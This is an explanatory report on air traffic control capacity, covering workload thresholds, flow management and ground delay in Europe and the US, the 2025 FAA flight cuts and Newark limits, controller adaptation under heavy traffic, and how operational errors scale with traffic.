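A simple formula with invented numbers shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a controller needs 60N + 0.9N² seconds to handle N flights an hour. The first term is a minute of routine work for each flight, and the second is the time spent on conflicts.

At 29 flights, the work takes 1,740 + 757 = 2,497 seconds, just within 70% of an hour (2,520 seconds). A thirtieth flight would bring it to 2,610 seconds. The table gives the limit at three thresholds and shows what happens if five unexpected flights arrive, or if routine work takes 72 seconds per flight instead of 60.

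| Threshold | Limit per hour | Time filled with five extra flights | Time filled if routine work takes 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 flights | 73% | 66% |
| 70% | 29 flights | 86% | 79% |
| 90% | 35 flights | 107% | 101% |

Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% of each hour allows 50% more work but only 40% more flights, because each additional flight adds more work than the one before. It also leaves little margin for error. At the 90% limit, underestimating the work by 20% would leave the controller with more than an hour's work to do in an hour. An error of that size is realistic, since MITRE's standard time for a spoken syllable was out by about 20%. Conflict work grows with the square of the traffic, so splitting the traffic between two controllers can reduce the total conflict work, though it adds handoffs.

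### Entries, occupancy and short peaks

CAPAN produces an entry count, the number of flights that enter a sector in a period, usually an hour. The MAP is an occupancy count, the number of flights in the sector at one time. The two are easy to confuse. At the workshop, Payne agreed, when asked, that multiplying the result of the old US formula by four would give an hourly capacity, but this is only true if flights stay in the sector for 15 minutes. If they stay for 9 minutes, 15 aircraft at a time means 100 an hour, not the 60 that multiplying by four gives.

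Planners can forecast an hourly entry count from fairly rough data, but the count doesn't show when flights bunch together. If 30 flights enter at even intervals and each stays 10 minutes, the controller has about five at a time. If half of them arrive in the first 10 minutes, the controller may have 15 at once, and the hourly count is still 30. The count is also the same whether a flight stays one minute or twenty. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* explains that services build a buffer into their limits to cover these weaknesses.

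Occupancy counts show bunching, but they need accurate and frequently updated predictions of when each aircraft will enter and leave. Payne recommends using peak occupancy for large sectors and entry counts for small ones. This makes sense because aircraft cross a small sector so quickly that few are inside at any moment, but each still needs a handoff in and a handoff out.

An occupancy limit also has to specify how long the traffic lasts. The FAA's slides describe a count for a single minute and an average that the controller can sustain over a longer period, such as ten minutes. A service that uses both can accept a brief peak and still act when a lower count persists.

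*A New Approach* (2014) describes US software that puts a whole 15-minute period on alert if predicted traffic exceeds the MAP in any one minute. In a sector with a MAP of 18, one minute at 19 aircraft and fourteen minutes at 12 would trigger the same alert as fifteen minutes at 19. The paper proposes basing alerts on the pattern of traffic across the period instead. Welch found that few of the daily peaks above 13 aircraft on one day at New York's en route centre lasted more than two minutes. A controller can handle a peak that short by putting off routine tasks, which isn't possible for a full 15 minutes.

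## How traffic is held back when it would exceed capacity

A capacity figure protects controllers only if somebody acts on it before the traffic arrives. Flow management starts months ahead with airline schedules and continues until an aircraft is circling outside a full sector. Early measures give controllers the least work but depend on uncertain forecasts. Late measures use better information, but controllers have to carry them out while they are busy.

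### From the season's schedule to the day before

At the most crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to take off or land at a given time. The airline normally loses a slot that it uses less than 80% of the time. The FAA has limited hourly flights at New York's JFK since 2008, and the Federal Register's *Operating Limitations at New York's John F. Kennedy International Airport* (2026) extends the limits to October 2028. Limits like these lower the daily peaks, but they can't adjust for a thunderstorm or a controller calling in sick.

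EUROCONTROL matches traffic to capacity across Europe, and a flow management position in each control centre does the same locally. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) describes how they work together. In the six days before a flight, staff compare forecast traffic with the sectors each centre expects to open. They draft a plan two days ahead and settle it the day before. In winter, centres have until 12:30 UTC to confirm their sectors and limits, and if a centre hasn't replied by 13:30, EUROCONTROL assumes it agrees.

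When forecast traffic exceeds a limit, staff first look for more capacity, for example by opening another sector. They can also move traffic to where there is room by rerouting flights or keeping them at a lower altitude. If neither is enough, they delay flights. EUROCONTROL may argue for a different solution, but the local flow position makes the final decision on whether to delay traffic into its own sectors.

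### A European overload

In an invented example, a sector can accept 30 flights an hour, and at 07:00 the forecast shows 38 entering between 10:00 and 11:00. The centre has no spare controllers to open another sector, and rerouting would overload a neighbouring sector. Staff at the flow position therefore ask EUROCONTROL for a regulation, a measure that limits entries by giving flights new departure times. They agree with EUROCONTROL on the sector, the period, the rate and the official reason for the delay.

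EUROCONTROL's software orders the 38 flights by when they would have entered the sector and spaces their entries two minutes apart. It then calculates each takeoff time from the entry time. If the flights were originally evenly spaced, the first leaves on time and each later flight waits about 25 seconds longer than the one before it. The average delay is about 8 minutes, and the last flight waits almost 16. Eight of the flights now enter after 11:00, so the regulation has to continue if the next hour is also busy.

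LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic service, explains that the airline receives the takeoff time no earlier than two hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand. The aircraft may take off from 5 minutes before that time to 10 minutes after it.

### An American overload

Suppose a US sector has a Monitor Alert Parameter of 15 and the forecast shows 19 aircraft, each taking 12 minutes to cross. About half are jets in a single stream, flying at 480 knots and 10 miles apart, so 48 enter every hour. Traffic managers decide that 19 is too many and ask the sector feeding the stream to space the jets 20 miles apart, a restriction called miles-in-trail. This cuts the stream to 24 jets an hour and the number of aircraft in the sector to about 14.

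Holding traffic back shifts the excess to the controller in the feeding sector. When 12 jets arrive there in 15 minutes and only 6 can leave, that controller has to slow, turn or hold the other 6. That may be manageable for a short peak, but not for a whole afternoon.

For longer overloads, the FAA's command centre delays flights before they take off. It uses a ground delay program when an airport is short of capacity and an airspace flow program when a region of airspace is. Both give each flight a departure time, which it must normally meet to within five minutes. For example, an airport might expect 50 arrivals an hour from 09:00 to noon but be able to accept only 35 because of low cloud. Without a ground delay program, 45 flights would be waiting to land by noon. The program keeps most of them at their departure airports.

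### Why flow managers prefer ground delay

An aircraft waiting at the gate burns little fuel, and no controller has to separate it from other traffic. An aircraft waiting in the air is limited by its fuel and takes up part of a sector's capacity while it waits. If flights that normally cross a sector in 10 minutes also hold there for 10 minutes, the controller is responsible for twice as many at once.

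The disadvantage of ground delay is that managers have to commit to it early. If the low cloud lifts at 10:00 instead of noon, a flight still at a gate three hours away can't use the landing times that open up. Managers may therefore accept a little airborne holding so that some aircraft are close enough to fill any gaps.

Delaying flights as a precaution has the same drawback. Pierre allows centres to request a precautionary regulation the day before, but only for the hours up to 09:00 UTC, because staff have time on the day to see whether later hours need one.

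### Why extra flights still arrive

A regulation does not delay aircraft that are already airborne when it begins or flights from outside the area EUROCONTROL manages. *ATFM Regulations*, a reference article, also lists exempt flights, such as those carrying heads of state or on search and rescue. The software does not delay flights that enter the regulated period late because of a change elsewhere on their route.

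Flights that keep to their departure times can still bunch together. In the European example, the entry times were two minutes apart, but each flight had a 15-minute window for takeoff. If the flight due at 10:00 left ten minutes late and the one due at 10:14 left four minutes early, both would enter at 10:10. All eight flights due between 10:00 and 10:14 could even enter together without breaking any rule, though this is very unlikely and smaller bunches are more likely.

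Services allow for this by setting limits below what a controller could handle. In the earlier invented example, a 70% limit left room for five unexpected flights, but a 90% limit did not.

Staff also leave a margin of time when capacity is about to fall. In Pierre's example, three regulated sectors merge into one at 10:00, and the combined sector's lower limit should apply from 09:50 so that traffic admitted at the higher rate has time to leave. A large sector needs longer than ten minutes. On days when traffic arrives as planned, these margins delay flights that the controller could have accepted.

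### What the delays cost in Europe

Flow management delayed European flights by an average of 2.4 minutes in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026). En-route limits accounted for 1.7 minutes of this, against a European Union target of 0.9. The target falls to 0.7 minutes in 2026, 0.6 in 2027, and 0.5 in 2028 and 2029, according to Zenner (2025), of EUROCONTROL.

EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report April 2026* (2026) gives an average en route delay of 0.70 minutes per flight for that month. This equals the target for the whole of 2026, but delays usually rise in summer. In one week of summer 2026, EUROCONTROL (2026) recorded 3.37 minutes of delay per flight, including delays caused by airports, though this was 39% lower than in 2025.

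These averages are low because most flights have no flow delay. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, on delays that IATA attributes to air traffic services. Between 2015 and October 2025, these delays affected 7.2 million flights and totaled 111.5 million minutes, or about 15 minutes per delayed flight. IATA put the cost at €16.1 billion, attributing 48% of it to lack of capacity and 23% to staffing.

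Lack of air traffic control capacity and staff is also the main cause of en route delay in recent data. EUROCONTROL attributed 79% of the delay to it in the week of 9–15 March 2026 and 73% in a week at the end of the month. The share for a whole year is probably lower, because storms cause more of the delay in summer.

Splitting delays into "capacity" and "staffing" understates how much a shortage of controllers matters. Under Pierre's definitions, a delay counts as staffing only if a centre can't provide the capacity it planned the day before. A centre that has been short of controllers for years can plan to open fewer sectors, and the resulting delays count as capacity.

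### Flight cuts during the 2025 shutdown

When a controller shortage lasts for weeks or years, delaying individual flights is not enough, and the schedule has to shrink. *Why $148,000 pay can't fix the air traffic controller shortage* (John, 2026) cites a US government analysis that found about 6% fewer controllers and 10% more flights than a decade ago.

During the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, controllers worked without pay from 3 October to 12 November. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut domestic flights at 40 busy airports between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. The cuts were to start at 4% on 7 November and rise to 6% on 11 November, 8% on 13 November and 10% on 14 November. A large airline risked a fine of up to $75,000 for each flight above its limit. The order also let short-staffed facilities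 stop providing some services to pilots flying under visual rules.

The flight cuts the FAA ordered during the 2025 government shutdown never exceeded 6%. The FAA's *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) records that the agency held them at that level on 12 November, the day the shutdown ended. The agency lowered them to 3% on 14 November and ended them on 17 November. Travel Weekly's *FAA lifts emergency flight reduction order* reports that staffing triggers, the alerts a facility sends when it is short of controllers, fell from 81 on 8 November to one on 16 November.

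The fall does not show that the cuts worked, because controllers' pay resumed in the same period. The FAA's evidence for making the cuts is also hard to assess. The agency cited voluntary safety reports and signs of stress in its safety data. Its *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) also cites a correlation between staffing and that stress. None of the three orders gives the numbers or explains why 10% was the right amount. A uniform cut is also imprecise when shortages move between facilities, though the FAA could still use airspace flow programs where a facility was short of staff.

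### The limits at Newark and in the northeast

Newark's limits have lasted much longer. Since July 2024, a group of controllers in Philadelphia, known as Area C, has handled the airspace around the airport. In spring 2025, Newark had equipment failures, a closed runway and too few controllers at the same time. The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) cut the airport's normal limit of 77 scheduled flights an hour to 56 during the runway work and 68 afterwards.

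The FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025) raised the limit to 72, effective 26 October 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* that the agency has since extended the limit until 30 October 2027.

| Order | Flights per hour | Certified controllers in Area C | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 56, then 68 | 24 | 38 |
| September 2025 | 72 | 22 | 46 |
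| June 2026 | 72 | 28 | 46 |

The limit went up between June and September 2025 even though Area C had lost two certified controllers, so it can't be a simple multiple of the number of controllers. Staffing was only one of the reasons for the original cut, and other factors may explain the increase. The orders do not show how the FAA calculated the limit. Even with the limit, only 75% of arrivals at Newark are on time.

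At JFK, LaGuardia and Washington National, the FAA relies on airlines to cut flights voluntarily. Normally, an airline that flies less can lose its slots, so the FAA has waived this rule for airlines that hand slots back. In June 2026 it extended the waiver to 30 October 2027. PolicyRisk's *FAA Grants Airports Staffing Relief Through 2027* puts the maximum an airline can hand back at 10% of its slots. Ryan reports that the radar facility for the New York area has 129 certified controllers against a target of 226, and the FAA does not expect to reach 70% of the target until after 2027.

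### What the airlines dispute

The airlines that commented on the Newark limits mostly supported them but disagreed about who should give up flights and when the limits should end. United, which operates about two-thirds of Newark's flights, asked for a return to formal slot controls. Spirit, a low-fare competitor, wanted no airline to hold more than half of the peak-hour flights. In the June 2025 order, the FAA replied that both requests were outside the order's scope, and that the Justice Department had monitored the talks for harm to competition.

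United later asked the FAA to return the limit to 77 by summer 2026 and to publish criteria for raising it. The FAA set no such criteria. In its September order, it said only that the Administrator may raise the limit if there is capacity for more flights without a significant increase in delays. It did accept United's suggestion to manage the schedule in half-hour blocks, which makes it harder for flights to bunch within the hour.

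Airlines complain that Europe's air traffic services have had years to fix the shortage. Cyprus Mail's *European air traffic delays more than double in a decade* (2025) reports IATA's finding that delays rose by 114% between 2015 and 2024, while flights rose by 6.7%. The figures exclude weather delays, and French and German services caused more than half of the delay. However, delay can be expected to rise faster than traffic once sectors are nearly full, because each extra flight also delays the ones behind it. The comparison therefore shows that capacity did not keep up with traffic, but it does not show that services became less efficient.

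CANSO, which represents the air traffic services, blames part of the problem on regulation. The EU sets targets for cost as well as delay, and employing spare controllers to reduce delay raises a centre's costs. According to International Airport Review's *CANSO urges EU to ease cost targets*, services cut their average unit cost to €46.62, below the target of €49.48, and increased the maximum number of sectors they opened by 7%. CANSO wants cost targets that leave more room for long-term investment in capacity, and says that recruiting and training enough controllers remains a major challenge.

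## How controllers change their methods as traffic rises

Flow management can't prevent every surge, so controllers sometimes receive more aircraft than anyone planned for. They cope partly by changing how they work. Jean-Claude Sperandio, a French ergonomist, described this in two papers from the 1970s. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, argued that a controller can usually do the same task in several ways, some of which take less effort. As demand rises, controllers use these easier methods more often and relax some of the standards they have set for themselves. This delays overload and makes it less abrupt when it comes.

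*The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995) summarises what Sperandio observed in 1971. In light traffic, controllers considered each aircraft's performance, geographical position and flight level. In heavier traffic, they looked only at the most critical information, the flight levels. Comparing levels is quick because the controller compares two numbers instead of projecting two paths. The summary does not give the number of controllers observed or the traffic level at which they switched.

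Mogford and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment by J. F. Coeterier, in which approach controllers put four, five, six or seven arrivals in order for each of two simulated runways. Three military airfields near one of the runways left little room for manoeuvre. Controllers' strategies became more alike as traffic increased, and they were more alike at every traffic level for the runway with less room. Coeterier attributed this to crowded airspace leaving few workable solutions, so that controllers have to plan earlier and improvise less. Controllers may therefore shift to standard methods partly because they have fewer alternatives, and not only to save effort.

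### The loop between workload and method

Sperandio describes a feedback loop. Traffic creates a demand, and the controller chooses a method for meeting it. The demand and the method together determine the workload. If the workload gets too high, the controller switches to a method that takes less effort, and the workload falls or rises more slowly. Some methods, such as holding aircraft outside the sector, also reduce the demand itself.

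In an invented example, a controller spends 90 seconds on each flight when working out a direct route for it, and 60 seconds when leaving it on the published route. With 20 flights an hour, direct routes take 30 minutes of work. If traffic rises to 30 flights, the controller can switch to published routes and still do only 30 minutes of work. Measuring only working time would not show that traffic had risen by half. At 40 flights the work takes 40 minutes, because the controller has no quicker method left.

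The loop also causes a problem for capacity models that add up fixed task times. A model that uses times recorded in moderate traffic will overstate the work in heavy traffic, when controllers take shortcuts. Times recorded in heavy traffic already include the shortcuts, so a limit based on them relies on controllers taking shortcuts routinely.

### What controllers give up first

In light traffic, a controller has time to chat with crews and find each flight the best route. As traffic builds, more flights stay on standard routes and the controller considers fewer facts about each one. *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, by Kraut, Mercer and colleagues, describes the next steps in a rating scale given to controllers in a NASA simulation. At level 3 of 6, controllers still provide extra services and look ahead for conflicts. At level 4, they put separation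 ahead of services. At level 5, they are mostly reacting to problems, and at level 6 they are falling behind and can't take on anything more. The researchers wrote these descriptions to explain the scale, so they are evidence of what people in the field expect, not a record of one controller going through each step.

Interviews support much of the same order. For *Behavioral Indicators in Air Traffic Control* (2021), Edwards, Seely and colleagues interviewed 65 controllers from a US tower, a TRACON and an en route centre. They reported that under high workload, controllers negotiate less with crews, plan fewer minutes ahead and stop keeping a back-up plan. The National Research Council adds that controllers may increase the spacing between aircraft, stack them in holding patterns, refuse them entry to the sector or ask a colleague to take over a task.

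Many of these steps shift the burden to crews or neighbouring controllers. Others make the controller's own work harder later. In a NASA test of how much traffic controllers could manage, one of the two controllers adjusted aircraft labels and called up route displays less often once traffic became unmanageable. Lee, Mercer and colleagues (2005), in *A Non-Linear Relationship Between Controller Workload, Task Load, and Traffic Density*, explain that controllers often used the labels to remember which aircraft they had handed off and which still needed attention. Adjusting the labels less often saves time but makes it easier to lose track of an aircraft.

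### Two controllers with the same tools

Kraut and colleagues compared two retired controllers, whom they call Alpha and Zulu, handling identical simulated traffic bound for Atlanta. Both had to keep aircraft separated and deliver each arrival within 25 seconds of its scheduled time. Their software could suggest routes, altitudes and speeds, and warn of conflicts. Alpha normally used the software to build a complete new route, then read that route to the crew. Zulu more often turned an aircraft onto a heading and turned it back later.

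In the busiest of the 17 trials, the two controllers, Alpha and Zulu, took an average of 583 actions each, compared with 374 in the other trials. Both gave more headings. Alpha took aircraft off their planned routes 5 times, compared with an average of about 0.7 in the other trials, and Zulu did so 15 times, compared with about 3.9. A heading is quick to issue, but the controller has to remember to bring the aircraft back on course later.

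The busy trial seems to have been harder on Alpha. Alpha's workload rating was 0.99 points above that controller's average for all trials, while Zulu's was 0.58 above. Alpha's arrivals also flew 16.9 miles beyond the 200-mile minimum, compared with 11.8 for Zulu's, though another controller handled part of each flight. This is possibly because Zulu was already using methods that work under pressure, while Alpha had to change methods in the middle of a peak. But with only two controllers and one busy trial, the gap could easily reflect skill or personality, and neither controller had used the new tools for more than about a week. Even so, the return to headings suggests that a tool's benefits in ordinary traffic may not carry over to the peaks, when controllers need help most.

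### Losing the picture

Controllers call their situation awareness "the picture" or, in American slang, "the flick". A controller who has lost the picture may still be giving aircraft instructions, but can only respond to problems as they appear.

The four participants in the NASA traffic test, two working controllers and two retired controllers or supervisors, agreed that traffic becomes unmanageable when the controller loses the picture. They considered safety compromised at that point, even if every aircraft was still properly separated. During training, one of them had been startled to notice an aircraft for the first time when it was in the middle of the sector and heading towards another. Only luck had put the two aircraft at different altitudes. The warning signs the participants listed included late handoffs and trouble finding an aircraft when its crew calls in. They also said that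 a controller close to the limit may feel fine until one more request, even a simple change of altitude, is too much.

Radio work may contribute to controllers' loss of awareness. The National Research Council cites a report that controllers find their awareness of traffic disturbed once they spend more than half their time talking to pilots. If so, a controller could lose track of the traffic well before all their time is taken up.

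To find the limit, Lee and colleagues had the two working controllers handle the same simulated sector separately, with every aircraft equipped for datalink. Traffic built up for 15 minutes and then stayed level for the rest of a 30- to 40-minute run. After each run, the group decided whether the traffic had been manageable. The researchers added four aircraft if it had been below the limit and removed two if it had been too much.

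| Sector | Moderate workload | Maximum manageable | Unmanageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardmore | 17.2 aircraft | 19.9 | 22.7 |
| Wichita Falls | 15.0 | 14.7 | 18.7 |
| Amarillo | Not tested | 21 | 23 |

The figures are averages for the busiest ten minutes. In the Ardmore and Wichita Falls sectors, four to six more aircraft raised the workload from moderate to unmanageable. The first two aircraft counts for Wichita Falls were nearly equal, but controllers issued 3 to 11 more clearances in the harder run.

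### Is the limit a cliff or a slope?

HindSight (2014), a safety magazine for air traffic staff, describes a "performance precipice" beyond the edge of safe performance, where controllers may lose their mental picture of the traffic. A later NASA simulation gives some support to the idea of a sudden change. Controllers working the Amarillo sector rated their workload as low with up to 16 aircraft, but the ratings climbed steeply between 16 and 22. An S-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line. Extending the trend from tests with up to 16 aircraft would have badly underestimated the workload at 22.

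In an FAA experiment, workload ratings showed no such jump and rose in a straight line as traffic increased from 14 to 38 aircraft (Hah, Willems and Phillips, 2006, *The effect of air traffic increase on controller workload*). The controllers worked in pairs, a radar controller and a data controller, which may have spread the load enough to prevent a sudden rise. Averaging could also hide jumps in individual controllers' workload. If one controller's workload jumps at 18 aircraft, another's at 24 and a third's at 30, the group average climbs fairly steadily.

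The NASA traffic test was informal and involved very few people, so it is weak evidence for a general threshold. Both groups also measured how hard the work felt, not how often controllers made mistakes. The safest conclusion for setting a limit is that a steady trend across a group of controllers doesn't rule out a sudden change for an individual. Controllers interviewed by Edwards and colleagues distinguished between losing the picture and having lost it, and said that in heavy traffic the loss happens in stages. A colleague may therefore have time to step in.

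### Why the last half-hour matters

The same traffic can be harder to handle after a busy period. Edwards, Gabets and colleagues tested this in *Task Demand Variation in Air Traffic Control* with eight retired controllers and a simulated sector feeding traffic into Phoenix. Each 90-minute run had three 20-minute periods of steady traffic, ordered either busy, light, busy or light, busy, light. Between periods, traffic changed gradually over ten minutes, so the experiment does not show how controllers respond to a sudden surge. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 6 every three minutes.

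| Order of traffic | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy, light, busy | 3.67 | 2.87 | 3.85 |
| Light, busy, light | 2.78 | 4.06 | 3.33 |

The two light periods in the second row had equivalent traffic, but the controllers rated the one after the busy period 0.55 points higher. The researchers suggest that heavy traffic uses up attention, which a quiet period can restore if it comes in time. They also suggest that starting with light traffic may leave controllers less alert, so the busy period that follows feels harder. Tiredness could also explain the higher rating, since fatigue ratings rose throughout the light, busy, light runs, from 2.71 to 3.03 and then 3.22. Delays left over from the busy period probably don't explain it, because the controllers had ten minutes to clear them.

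Edwards, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *The relationship between workload and performance in air traffic control*, analysed the same simulation and found that workload ratings started rising slightly before traffic did and started falling slightly after it. Controllers may have been preparing for traffic they could see coming and taking time to wind down afterwards.

The 2017 paper also covers runs in which software found and resolved conflicts, leaving the controllers to keep arrivals on schedule and monitor the software. The software lowered workload ratings in all three periods of the runs where traffic went from light to busy to light, but made little difference in the runs that went from busy to light to busy. In the final busy period, the average rating was slightly higher with the software (3.98) than without it (3.85). The researchers suggest that controllers who do less of the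 work themselves may need more effort to build a mental picture of the traffic as it rises, but the difference is too small to establish this.

A sector limit usually doesn't account for a controller's recent workload. Two controllers with 15 aircraft each may have very different reserves if one has just worked through a 40-minute peak. A supervisor deciding who should take extra traffic needs to know each controller's current and recent load.

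### Performance as a late warning

Controllers can keep results steady as traffic rises but have less spare capacity for emergencies. The National Research Council considers it reasonable to suspect that errors would then increase, but found little direct evidence that they do. Adaptation could explain the lack of evidence, because it would keep most busy periods free of errors. But this explanation is hard to test because it fits both errors and their absence, so the claim that spare capacity shrinks needs separate evidence.

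In the Phoenix simulation's busy, light, busy runs without the conflict software, arrivals' average delay fell from 13.9 seconds in the first period to 1.7 seconds early in the last. But the 2017 analysis by Edwards and colleagues shows that timing became less consistent. The average doesn't reflect this because early arrivals cancel out late ones. The standard deviation of the delay, a measure of its spread, was 21 seconds in the final busy period, compared with 13 to 14 seconds in the other busy periods.

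Punctuality also slipped around the times when the researchers had scheduled conflicts, which suggests that controllers let arrivals run off schedule to keep aircraft apart. In the runs that went from busy to light and back to busy, delays tended to rise and fall with workload. The correlation was 0.39 without the conflict software and 0.58 with it. Punctuality, a secondary goal, therefore worsened gradually, and a service could use it as a warning before separation suffers. The warning would be unreliable, though, because the correlation was close to zero in the runs that went from light to busy and back to light.

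Sperandio proposed using changes in working methods as an indirect measure of load. Controllers already judge each other's load in a similar way. Of the 65 whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed, 64 recognised the idea that certain behaviours show when a colleague is near the limit. They mentioned repeated requests to "say again", mixed-up call signs, loud typing and stamping on the foot pedal. Most experienced controllers could name their own signs, but said it was easier to spot other people's. Nobody had formally taught them what to look for, which leaves trainees at a disadvantage.

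Controllers also listed mixed-up call signs and purely reactive control as signs of fatigue, so the signs are not specific to heavy traffic. The researchers drew the lists from interviews and did not check them against recorded performance, so the study does not show how often the signs appear without trouble following, or how much time they give a supervisor to act.

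## Why errors also happen in light and moderate traffic

Controllers also make mistakes when their workload is well below their limit. *An Examination of the Operational Error Database* (Rodgers, 1993) contains two FAA studies of mistakes at US en route centres. The first, by David Schroeder and Lendell Nye, covers 2,048 operational errors and deviations from 1985 to 1988. In a deviation, aircraft stay properly separated, but one enters another controller's airspace without approval. For each event, the centre's staff recorded how many aircraft the controller was handling and rated the traffic's complexity from 1 to 5.

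Only 36% of the events happened at above-average complexity, with 39% at average complexity and 25% below it. Controllers were handling nine aircraft on average. They had six or fewer in 31% of cases and twelve or more in 24%.

The complexity ratings are rough. Staff rated some traffic with three aircraft as above average in complexity and some with 25 as average. At Denver, 53% of the events happened at above-average complexity, compared with 21% at Miami. Schroeder and Nye could not tell whether the traffic differed between the two or staff rated it differently.

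In the second study, Rodgers and Nye tested whether errors in heavy traffic were more serious. They found no sign of this in 1,053 errors from 1988 to 1991. Of the errors in "easy" traffic, 27% were moderately severe, compared with 31% in "complex" traffic, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only 15 errors were major, with the aircraft less than half a mile apart horizontally and less than 500 feet apart vertically, and the controllers involved were handling from 2 to 15 aircraft. Severity depended more on whether the controller had noticed the problem. When the controller knew that an error was developing, 21% of errors were moderately severe, compared with 30% overall.

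### Errors per hour

Neither study had data on how long controllers worked at each traffic level, as both pairs of researchers acknowledge, so these figures do not show that light traffic is more dangerous than heavy traffic. If controllers spend most of their time in light traffic, many errors will happen there even if each hour is fairly safe.

As an illustration with invented working hours, suppose that Schroeder and Nye's percentages describe 100 errors in 100,000 hours of work, and that controllers spent half of those hours in traffic of below-average complexity.

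| Complexity | Share of errors | Share of time (invented) | Errors per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Average | 39% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Above average | 36% | 15% | 2.4 |

The hourly error rate in traffic of above-average complexity is almost five times the rate in traffic of below-average complexity. The rate would be higher in the less complex traffic only if controllers spent less than about 42 minutes in it for every hour they spent in the more complex traffic.

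The shares of errors are still useful for judging what a traffic limit can achieve. A limit that removed every hour of above-average complexity would prevent at most 36% of these errors, however dangerous those hours were, so a service needs other protections against the rest.

Missing data on working time also makes other findings about errors harder to interpret. *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature* (Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues, 2006) covered 154 documents and found that a relatively high percentage of errors happened in a controller's first 20 minutes on position. Taking over a sector may well be risky, but the percentage could also be high because every turn at a position includes a first 20 minutes, while only the longer ones include a second hour. The review recommends collecting data on normal operations so that researchers can compare them with the conditions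 in which errors happen.

### How errors rise with traffic

*NextGen and Safety*, a set of FAA slides (Murphy, 2007), uses en route centres' computer records to work out how long sectors held each number of aircraft. Errors were most common when a controller had 8 to 10 aircraft, but sectors most often held 4 and rarely held more than 10. Errors were therefore concentrated in moderate traffic partly because very heavy traffic was rare.

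Murphy's fitted curve for errors from 2002 to 2005 is:

errors per million hours = 2.63 × n^2.43

Here n is the number of aircraft in the sector. The curve gives one error about every 13,000 hours with four aircraft, and one every 450 hours with sixteen.

Studies of daily totals also found that errors rise faster than traffic. Hansen and Zhang (2004), in *The Safety of Efficiency*, estimated that errors rise with traffic to the power 1.78, so a day with twice the traffic would have about 3.4 times the errors. Seelhorst and Hansen, in *Temporal Analysis of Operational Errors at Air Traffic Control Facilities*, used later data and found an exponent of about 2 for TRACONs and 2.5 to 2.6 for en route centres. Like Rodgers and Nye, they found no link between traffic volume and error severity.

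The first estimate for TRACONs was only 1.3, because four of the facilities each work like several smaller ones combined. Merging two identical TRACONs doubles both traffic and errors, which hides the steeper rise in errors within each. The TRACON figures are also less reliable because they depended on people reporting errors, whereas software detected errors at en route centres. During a 45-day audit of the New York TRACON in 2005, recorded errors were about 46 times what the model would otherwise predict.

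The exponent varies between centres and over time. Murphy compared five centres before and after they received software that helps controllers predict conflicts. The exponent fell from 2.2 to 1.3 at Washington and rose from 1.4 to 1.7 at Chicago, although Chicago's overall error rate fell.

### Why pairs of aircraft matter

A loss of separation usually involves two aircraft, so errors, like conflict work, should grow roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. With n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so errors should grow roughly with the square of the traffic. The table compares the number of pairs with the error rate from Murphy's curve.

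| Aircraft in sector | Pairs | Errors per million hours | Errors per million hours, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 76 | 13 |
| 8 | 28 | 410 | 15 |
| 16 | 120 | 2,200 | 18 |

As traffic increases from 4 to 16 aircraft, the hourly error rate rises 29-fold, but the rate per pair of aircraft rises by only about 45%. Most of the increase in errors could come from having more pairs to separate, without controllers becoming much worse at handling each one. But this calculation probably understates the effect of workload. Sectors that hold 16 aircraft tend to be large, so a typical pair there is farther apart and less likely to come into conflict.

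Other studies support the idea that interactions between aircraft matter more than the number of aircraft alone. In an FAA comparison of errors with routine traffic at Indianapolis, the number of intersecting flight paths helped distinguish the two in low-altitude sectors. For *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025), controllers at Maastricht rated the complexity of individual flights, and their ratings depended mostly on possible interactions with other flights.

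Nine aircraft may be moderate traffic in a large sector and heavy traffic in a small one, so some errors that appear to have happened in moderate traffic probably happened in traffic that was heavy for the sector. *The Relationship of Sector Characteristics to Operational Errors* (Rodgers, Mogford and Mogford, 1998) found that the sectors with the most errors at Atlanta's en route centre were smaller than the others. *Relationship of Complexity Factor Ratings With Operational Errors* (Pfleiderer, Manning and Goldman, 2007) also found more errors in smaller sectors at Indianapolis.

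Weather can also make a moderate number of aircraft difficult to handle. Hansen and Zhang found more errors on days when flights took longer than usual, even after accounting for the amount of traffic. Investigators listed weather as a source of complexity in 20% of errors on those days, compared with 12% on other days.

### What goes wrong in light traffic

Some mistakes have little to do with how busy the controller is. Communication problems contributed to about 30% of the events in Schroeder and Nye's study, whether the controller had far fewer aircraft than usual for that centre or far more. In about 20% of the errors in the 1988–91 data, a pilot read back a clearance incorrectly and the controller did not notice. This can happen with only two aircraft in the sector, and the controller may have no reason to look for a conflict until one is close.

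By contrast, mistakes in entering flight data or updating flight strips contributed to 16% of events in the lightest traffic and 37% in the heaviest, as one would expect if busy controllers fall behind with record-keeping.

Poor coordination with other controllers contributed to 42% of events in the lightest traffic, compared with 27% in ordinary traffic. Boredom is one possible reason, but the way the FAA classified events may be another. An aircraft that enters a neighbouring controller's airspace without approval counts as a deviation even if no other aircraft is nearby, and such an event is often a failure of coordination.

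### Does quiet work make controllers less attentive?

Underload means having too little work to stay attentive. A controller with a few well-separated aircraft might scan the screen less often, accept smaller margins, or respond slowly when a conflict appears. The National Research Council cites errors in traffic of low to moderate complexity as a reason to study underload as well as overload.

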